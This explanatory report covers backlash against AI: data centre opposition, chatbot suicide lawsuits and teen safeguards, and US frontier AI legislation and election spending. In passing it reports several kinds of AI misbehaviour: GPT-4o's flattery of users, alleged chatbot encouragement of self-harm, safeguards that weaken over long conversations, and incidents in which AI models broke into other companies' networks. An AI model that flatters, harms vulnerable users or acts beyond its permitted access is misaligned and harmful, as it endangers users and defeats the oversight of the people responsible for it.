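Measurements of air pollution near xAI's site in Memphis are limited. A contractor hired by the city tested the air on two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous level of the ten pollutants it looked for. Critics noted that it had not measured ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee used satellite readings and found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. This suggests that the turbines added to pollution in an area that already had too much, which two days of sampling could easily miss, but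 a rise in peaks does not show how much residents inhaled over a year.

Data centres make constant noise, but it carries only a short distance. The Virginia auditors found that the hum of cooling fans was rarely loud enough to damage hearing or break local rules, though it seriously bothered some people living close by. Turbines are louder, and Southaven residents have complained about the ones there. Distance and sound barriers reduce the noise, so a county can address it through zoning instead of a ban.

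### Jobs and tax revenue

Opponents say data centres bring few jobs, and they are right about permanent ones. Project Blue's first phase was to create 180 permanent jobs. If the $3.6 billion price covers that phase alone, that is $20 million of investment per job. Construction employs far more people, but for a few years at most.

Tax revenue varies more. Loudoun County gets nearly a third of its local revenue from data centres, which has let it keep other taxes down. Tucson would have received $10 million a year, but the office of a Pima County supervisor who opposed the land sale estimated that the state's exemption for servers would cost the county, city and state about $200 million in all, according to Tucson Agenda's *RIP Project Blue*. That estimate assumes that Beale would have built there without the exemption. A place with low taxes on equipment and generous exemptions can get the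 power lines but very little tax revenue.

### What companies have offered

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of supplying its data centres and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. OpenAI made a similar promise about electricity costs that month, and in March several large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect other customers from higher bills.

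These promises deal with the wires and power stations that a utility builds for a particular customer. They do less about the problem in PJM, where a company can pay all its charges and still raise everyone else's bills by pushing up the auction price. Anthropic went further in February by also promising to estimate and cover its effect on prices. Nobody has yet published an independent check on whether any of the companies has paid what it promised. Davis reports in *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says* that opponents of the SpaceX campus in Arizona want enforceable commitments on renewable energy for much the same reason.

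Other developers plan to generate their own electricity. Pacifico Energy has air permits for a campus in West Texas with 7.65 gigawatts of private gas, solar and storage, according to Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S*. The Arizona commissioner who supported Project Baccara cited its private supply as a reason, since other customers would not pay for it. But on-site gas replaces complaints about bills with complaints about air pollution, which may be a good trade in an empty part of Texas but was a bad one for Boxtown.

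Companies are also building data centres abroad, including a very large OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi. Cheap energy and local investors explain that choice better than American protests do, although public hostility at home makes building abroad more attractive.

There is little evidence that the companies' pledges have reduced opposition. The number of opposition groups more than doubled in the quarter when companies made most of the pledges. The value of disrupted projects then fell by about half in the second quarter, which could reflect the pledges, better choice of sites or fewer projects coming up for a vote. In September most Americans still opposed an AI data centre in their community. People who distrust AI companies have no particular reason to believe their promises, so binding rates set by a regulator would probably persuade more of them.

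### How much opposition could delay frontier AI

Suppose that computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year and that opponents remove a share *s* of it for good. The industry then reaches any given level of capacity later than it would have. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, has to grow until it makes up the loss, which takes

delay in years = −ln(1 − *s*) / ln(*g*)

If capacity triples every year, blocking 10% of it delays growth by about five weeks, and blocking half delays it by about seven and a half months. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power had been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The delays at that rate, shown in the second column below, are slightly shorter.

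| Share blocked | Delay if growth continues at 3.3 a year | Delay to a level planned for three years ahead, if growth itself slows |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| **10%** | 5 weeks | 4 months |
| **25%** | 3 months | 1 year |
| **50%** | 7 months | 3 years |

The third column shows a worse case for the industry. The formula assumes that companies keep building at the old pace on top of what survives. But they pay for new data centres partly with revenue from existing ones, and investors may lose interest if sites become hard to find. If opponents block a share *s* of each year's growth and the next year's growth depends on what companies managed to build, the annual growth factor falls from *g* to *g* raised to the power 1 − *s*. Blocking 10% then cuts it from 3.3 to about 2.9. The delay grows over time instead of staying fixed, so capacity planned for *T* years from now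 arrives *T* × *s* / (1 − *s*) years late.

Local opposition has probably blocked only a small share of AI data centre capacity so far. Epoch AI put the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Heatmap counted 4.7 gigawatts of data centre capacity as cancelled that year. If all of it had been for AI, had been due to open immediately and had never found another site, opponents would have cut the total by about 14%, equivalent to a delay of six weeks. All three assumptions exaggerate the effect. Opponents disrupted more projects in 2026, but the industry was also larger by then.

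Temporary pauses slow the growth of AI capacity even less. If a fifth of the world's AI capacity were in Texas and all of that share arrived four months late, the world would reach a given level of capacity about three weeks late.

These figures may be too high, because when chips are scarcer than sites, a company that loses a site can install the chips elsewhere and lose almost nothing. They may also be too low, because lists of blocked projects omit those that developers expected to lose and so never proposed. The largest training runs also need enormous campuses, which are the hardest to place, so a few refusals could matter more to frontier developers than the averages suggest. Even so, opposition would have to block at least a quarter of new capacity, year after year and in most countries, to slow frontier AI by much.

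### Local harms and national grievances

Neighbours' complaints about noise, turbine exhaust or a strained water supply are usually justified. The data centre causes the harm, which can be substantial, and distance, a permit or a different cooling system would reduce it. The same complaints are weak against a quiet, air-cooled building on a grid with spare power. People in the PJM grid region are right that data centres have raised their bills, but a ban in one county would barely help, because the same auction sets the price across the region. Changing who pays for new supply would help more.

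The common objections in the first Data Center Watch summary were local ones, such as bills, water, noise and property values. For someone who mainly fears losing a job to AI, or humans losing control of it, opposing a nearby data centre is symbolic unless limits cover most of the places where companies might build.

Backlash has stopped some projects and delayed many more. It has made building more expensive, through lawsuits, redesigns and promises to pay for power, and it has changed how some data centres operate, as at Project Blue. Developers often move all or part of a project to another jurisdiction. Project Blue went ahead under the county's jurisdiction after the city rejected it, Singapore's developers moved to Johor, and xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis campus in Mississippi.

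## Chatbots, children and suicide: how lawsuits changed safety work

Companies can offer chatbots to teenagers without the kind of permit that lets neighbours contest a data centre. Families who believe a chatbot contributed to a death have instead gone to court afterwards. They first sued Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters, in October 2024. By December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits in California and separate ones from nine states.

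Without waiting for a verdict, Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations, and OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Outside tests suggest that several of the new safeguards work poorly. Nobody knows how often chatbots make people suicidal. There is little sign that work on these safeguards took resources away from research on catastrophic risk, but companies publish too little about their staffing to settle the question.

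### The families' suits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to MarketBeat, she alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, so no jury heard her claims. Conway's ruling did not bind other courts, but it showed developers that they might have to defend a chatbot in court as a product, against claims that its design was defective.

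Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by evading the safeguards.

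Seven more suits followed in November. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court (2026) coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases and paused them until a single judge could take over. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it, but the order was procedural and did not address who was right. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that it had persuaded the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. As of 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

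Many of the people in these cases were adults, although the public debate is mostly about children. Five of the first eight coordinated cases involve a death, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. The plaintiffs' lawyers blame features that affect users of any age. They say ChatGPT remembers intimate details, mimics empathy, flatters the user and is available at any hour, so it can take the place of other people.

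### Why the states sued over deception

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while it encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and collected children's data without their parents' consent. The state seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a ruling that Sam Altman is personally liable. It had already opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025, according to a press release from the Attorney General.

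Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out.

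A family that sues for wrongful death has to show that the chatbot helped cause the death. A state that sues over deception can generally win penalties by showing that the company misled consumers, which is easier to prove because advertisements and internal documents can serve as evidence. This approach worked against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media and added child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

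OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants states to write rules for the whole industry. In a private suit over the Florida State University shooting, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

### What the companies and California changed

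| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| **September 2025** | OpenAI introduced parental controls, including quiet hours and alerts in some emergencies |
| **October 2025** | California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| **November 2025** | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18, and OpenAI added mental-health tests to its system cards |
| **January 2026** | OpenAI began estimating users' ages, and SB 243 took effect |
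| **February 2026** | OpenAI retired the GPT-4o model from ChatGPT |
| **August 2026** | OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens |

The parental controls are the change most clearly linked to a lawsuit, because OpenAI promised them within days of the Raine family's filing. To use them, a parent has to create an account and link it to the teenager's. Age prediction is meant to identify teenagers who have not given their real age. A model estimates age from signs such as the topics someone discusses and the hours they are active, and suspected minors get the restricted version.

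ChatGPT for Teens combines these controls with a study mode, reminders to take breaks, and a sensitive-content filter that the teenager cannot turn off. OpenAI also wrote new rules for how its models should treat minors. Under these rules, the models should not use romantic language or imply that they have feelings, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

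Character.AI went further by removing open-ended chat for minors, after first limiting them to two hours a day. Minors could still use the app for activities such as making videos and stories. Companionship was the main reason people used the app, so Character.AI gave up more with this change than OpenAI did with parental controls.

System cards are the reports that developers publish on how they tested a model. OpenAI's system cards had long covered self-harm, and from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 they also covered signs of psychosis or mania and whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional reliance. When it launched the teen version, OpenAI promised to add tests specific to users under 18. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, called this the right commitment.

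SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone might be misled, and requires operators to publish a protocol for handling suicidal users. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day that he vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared that the stricter bill would amount to a total ban on teenagers using chatbots.

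### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Adam Raine had used GPT-4o, a model known for flattering people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model praise almost anything users said. The company said it had given too much weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users were distraught. Some said they had lost a friend or a partner, and OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within about a day. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, with petitions and a hashtag, but OpenAI did not bring the model back.

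OpenAI was therefore under pressure from two sides. Families were suing over what they said was emotional dependence on the model, while other customers were begging to keep it. These customers' losses were real, and some said the model had helped them through illness or isolation. But their distress also supported the families' claim.

The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to retire GPT-4o, but they may not have been the deciding factor. Companies regularly retire old models because running them for few customers is expensive, and OpenAI had tried to remove GPT-4o before the Raine family sued.

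### How many people are at risk

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. It also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so different methods could produce quite different figures.

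This estimate counts suicidal people who talk to ChatGPT, whether or not they became suicidal because of it. Distressed people may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour. The estimate also doesn't show whether users are worse off than other people. In a federal survey, about 1.5% of American adults reported having made a suicide plan in the previous year. OpenAI's yearly figure would be 0.15% if it counted the same people each week, and nearly 8% if it counted entirely different people each week. The survey's figure lies between the two.

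The number of lawsuits, a few dozen, also can't show whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, and about 31% of adults used ChatGPT in a given week in early 2026. If users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, roughly 15,000 people a year would use ChatGPT in the weeks before their deaths even if it had no effect on them. Chat logs are better evidence in an individual case, since they can show whether the chatbot gave someone dangerous information or talked them out of seeking help.

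Experiments have produced mixed results. In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks, with different kinds of conversation. By the end, people who had used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

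Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults with mental-health problems. After four weeks with Therabot, participants with depression had about half as many symptoms on average, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations and were ready to step in, so the trial shows that a chatbot can help under supervision. Most teenagers use ChatGPT without such supervision.

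Neither study could have detected an effect on suicide. Suicide kills about one American in 7,000 each year, so there would probably be no such deaths in a trial of a thousand people. The best evidence researchers could get would come from matching the companies' records to health data over several years, but no company has published such a study.

### Tests of the new safeguards

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that in its own tests, its latest model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

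Outside testers have been less impressed. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts in November 2025. It found that the chatbots often responded well to a clear statement of distress in a short exchange, but that their safeguards weakened over longer conversations. OpenAI had admitted the same problem on the day the Raine family sued. The assessment also found that the companies had improved suicide prevention, but that the chatbots missed signs of eating disorders, mania and psychosis. One would expect this pattern if the companies had worked hardest on the harm they were being sued over.

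The most detailed test of the teen version is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the Youth AI Safety Institute, the group's research arm. It used more than 4,000 prompts, repeating the same ones before and after the August 2026 launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to refer users to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Parents were alerted only when an account had weeks of such conversations.

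Age prediction did no better. Over many days of testing, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company could make it safe.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This could explain the missing alerts, though the institute says it confirmed that its accounts were in the new mode. It would not explain the missed referrals, because referrals are made inside the conversation and do not depend on a parent's settings. The institute takes money from AI companies, and OpenAI helps fund its parent organisation, but this funding would be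 a reason to judge the product leniently.

A company may deliberately make its alert system wait for a longer history, because most alerts about rare events are false. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide in a given week, and a detector correctly classifies 99% of them and 99% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 149 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so seven out of eight alerts would be mistaken. A parent who gets several false alarms may ignore the next one, and a teenager may move to an account the parent cannot see. Waiting for more evidence reduces these errors but misses a child who mentions suicide only once. OpenAI has not published how often its alerts are wrong or how long they take, so parents cannot judge whether it has balanced these risks well.

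### Did child safety compete with work on catastrophic risk?

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide do not explain the best-documented cuts to research on controlling advanced AI. In 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to research how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. It dissolved the team in May 2024, five months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and more than a year before the Raine case. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It is still reasonable to worry that lawsuits draw scarce staff towards present harms, because researchers who can test whether a model encourages self-harm could instead be testing whether it deceives its developers.

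Later staffing news suggests that the two kinds of work overlap somewhat. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness, the job of managing severe risks from OpenAI's models, and cited both the models' effects on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws. Soon afterwards Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, moved to Anthropic and joined its alignment team under Leike. But one job advertisement and one researcher's career are weak evidence. No leading developer publishes how many people or how much computing power it devotes to each kind of risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether child safety work grew by taking resources from other work.

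The technical problems overlap more clearly. A model that tells a delusional user what he wants to hear has learned to win approval instead of serving his interests. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk fear the same failure in a more capable model that learns to please whoever grades it. Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are also dangerous when the user is trying to build a weapon. Work on either problem should help with both current harms and catastrophic risks. Age prediction, parental alerts and study hours protect children, but they would not stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers.

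Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* in October 2025 that companies must show they can manage today's risks before anyone trusts them with more powerful systems. If a company cannot get a chatbot to refer a suicidal teenager to a helpline three times out of four, there is little reason to believe its assurances about a system whose failures are harder to notice.

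The states have connected chatbot harms to the wider risks of advanced AI. Florida argues in its complaint that ChatGPT is defective partly because OpenAI's own leaders have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and because the company dissolved its safety teams. The October suits cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

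This interest in AI agents stems from an incident in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced that 15 states wanted an explanation. Ten weeks later Bird sued OpenAI over harm to children, with a separate claim about its testing of autonomous agents.

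Concern about children has given state officials a way to raise catastrophic risk in court, at least for now, but they may not gain much from it. Judges know how to order a warning label or an age check, but to issue an order about self-improving models they would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment. If the cases end in a settlement like Meta's, the child-safety demands will probably survive, and those about catastrophic risk will probably be dropped first.

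Lawsuits over broken promises could also make companies more secretive. OpenAI's pledge on computing power and its estimate of how many users are suicidal are useful to the public, but plaintiffs can now use them against the company. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise other companies to promise and measure less. Laws that require companies to test for these harms and publish the results would take away the option of staying silent.

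### Is the chatbot a real target?

A teenager's suicide is as serious as any harm in these cases, but no one knows how many such deaths chatbots have contributed to. The evidence does not establish that there is an epidemic or that chatbots are harmless. In some cases the alleged conversations, if the logs confirm them, make it plausible that the chatbot contributed alongside other causes. The families therefore have good reason to target chatbots' encouragement of self-harm, since stopping it would remove that contribution whether or not it prevented a particular death.

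The remedies vary in how well they fit the harm. Making chatbots behave better in long conversations would protect users of any age. A teen mode protects only minors whom OpenAI recognises as minors, and could not have helped the three adults among the first five deaths. Keeping teenagers off chatbots altogether would stop chatbots from harming them, but whether it made them safer would depend on what they did instead. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares it to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that argument, but a lonely 15-year-old without ChatGPT might talk to a parent, to nobody, or to an app with no safeguards. For someone who mainly fears a loss of human control over AI, parental controls are only a symbolic victory, because they don't address that risk.

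Backlash led Character.AI to end open-ended chat for minors and OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats teenagers and people in distress. It has also made chatbots more expensive to offer, through settlements, legal fees and extra testing. It did not noticeably delay new models, which OpenAI kept releasing throughout. Some teenagers shut out of one app probably switch to another or register as adults, but nobody has measured how many.

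## Campaigns for frontier AI laws and a ban on superintelligence

The families suing OpenAI want changes to a product their children used. Other campaigners want laws on frontier models in general, including future ones, and some want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. Since 2024 these campaigners have failed to get a strong bill enacted in California, won weaker laws in California, New York and Illinois, and helped defeat an attempt in Congress to block state AI laws.

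The laws campaigners won mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but let companies decide whether to release a model. Public anger was evident in the 2026 elections, but it was less clearly a cause of the laws, because legislators did much of the work before many voters cared about the subject.

### When companies get the rules they want

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated corporate takeovers, and found that managers usually got the rules they preferred. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2012) summarizes the explanation as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

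A minister wins no votes by mastering the details of an obscure subject, so she relies on people who already know them. Most of these people work for the companies involved, and few reporters check the result. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the argument, explains that politics becomes noisy when many voters take a sustained interest. A politician can then gain by opposing the companies, and their expertise counts for less.

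American evidence is similar. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Voters often notice the issues that unite all of business.

However, FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) reports that later researchers found salience isn't an inherent property of an issue, so campaigners can try to raise it and companies can try to keep it low. The theory also fits AI less well because Culpepper was writing about managers who broadly wanted the same thing. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of AI regulation, while OpenAI's president and some of its investors have paid for campaigns to keep regulation light.

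If Culpepper is right, AI companies should usually get the policies they want on technical questions, such as how to test a model, but not on questions that voters follow closely.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

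The legislature passed the bill comfortably in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's members of Congress opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

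Polls gave Newsom little reason to fear voters. A poll for the bill's supporters found 77% of Californians in favour, while another, for the California Chamber of Commerce, described the bill very differently and found 28%. People whose answers depend that much on the description have probably not thought much about the bill and are unlikely to punish a governor for vetoing it.

### The 99–1 vote and later attempts at preemption

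Preemption means using federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill by one vote, and the bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In a clear example of quiet politics, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no.

Once people noticed the ban on state AI laws, forty state attorneys general, many Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he saw that he had lost. State officials were also defending their own powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against imitating singers' voices. Most of the objections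 came from organised groups and officials, so the vote is only indirect evidence of pressure from the wider public.

Supporters of preemption kept trying. Late in 2025, Republican leaders failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many of them, and the industry's largest political group was still campaigning for such a law at the November election.

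These attempts fit Culpepper's theory fairly well. The ban passed while it was buried in a long bill and lost when senators had to vote on it separately. Its supporters then turned to the executive branch, where nobody has to cast a recorded vote.

### California, New York and Illinois

| Measure | Status | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, California** | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, yearly outside audit, ability to shut models down, no release of unreasonably dangerous models |
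| **SB 53, California** | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| **RAISE Act, New York** | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| **SB 315, Illinois** | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended making companies more transparent. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law's full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. Experts, a persistent state senator and Anthropic, which endorsed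 the bill, did more to get it passed than public outcry did.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, negotiated in private, turned the bill into a disclosure law by removing the bar on releases. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and brought much of the text into line with California's.

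In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law is weak evidence that declining public legitimacy leads to tighter regulation of AI. It was adopted as public opposition to AI was growing, and it is stricter than its predecessors. But a single law doesn't establish a trend, and legislators may have added audits because two other states had already covered the basic requirements.

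### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep models from hacking other systems.

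The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as "a start".

The agreement originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The government task force that agreed the dates has a 120-day term, according to *Super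 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so it may no longer exist by the time an auditor finds a problem.

Like the nuclear utilities' inspection scheme, the accord relies on an industry to police itself, but it does not make the companies share the cost of a rival's accident.

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and Republicans were worried about the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions both pressures, along with a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The hacking incidents explain the pact's content better than public opinion does, since its language on unintended access describes them almost exactly. Public opinion may explain why Trump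 then spent about half an hour taking reporters' questions, with the executives standing behind him, five weeks before an election. The same day, he repeated his support for building data centres quickly, though they were the part of the industry that voters most disliked.

The government has also kept some of its rules private, including the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. On 9 September a coalition of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government should develop such a framework openly. Officials and companies can still settle the details of a policy in private when the press is covering the subject heavily.

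### What $79 million bought in the midterms

American companies and rich donors can give unlimited sums to super PACs, political committees that campaign for or against candidates without formally coordinating with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two rival networks.

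Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the non-profit did not spend the money on elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

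Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

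Leading the Future showed other legislators that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. But it did not get an opponent of regulation elected, and Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If he is right, the network drew more attention to AI, when the industry would do better if people ignored the issue. The result is also a warning to the other side, because Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one and still lost.

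The networks became more cautious after the primary. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

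Headlines after the election gave a larger figure, $250 million, which combined crypto and AI spending. About $170 million of it was crypto money, including most of what was spent on the costliest defeat, in Ohio (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*), but the AI industry's own losses were much smaller, partly because it had avoided close contests.

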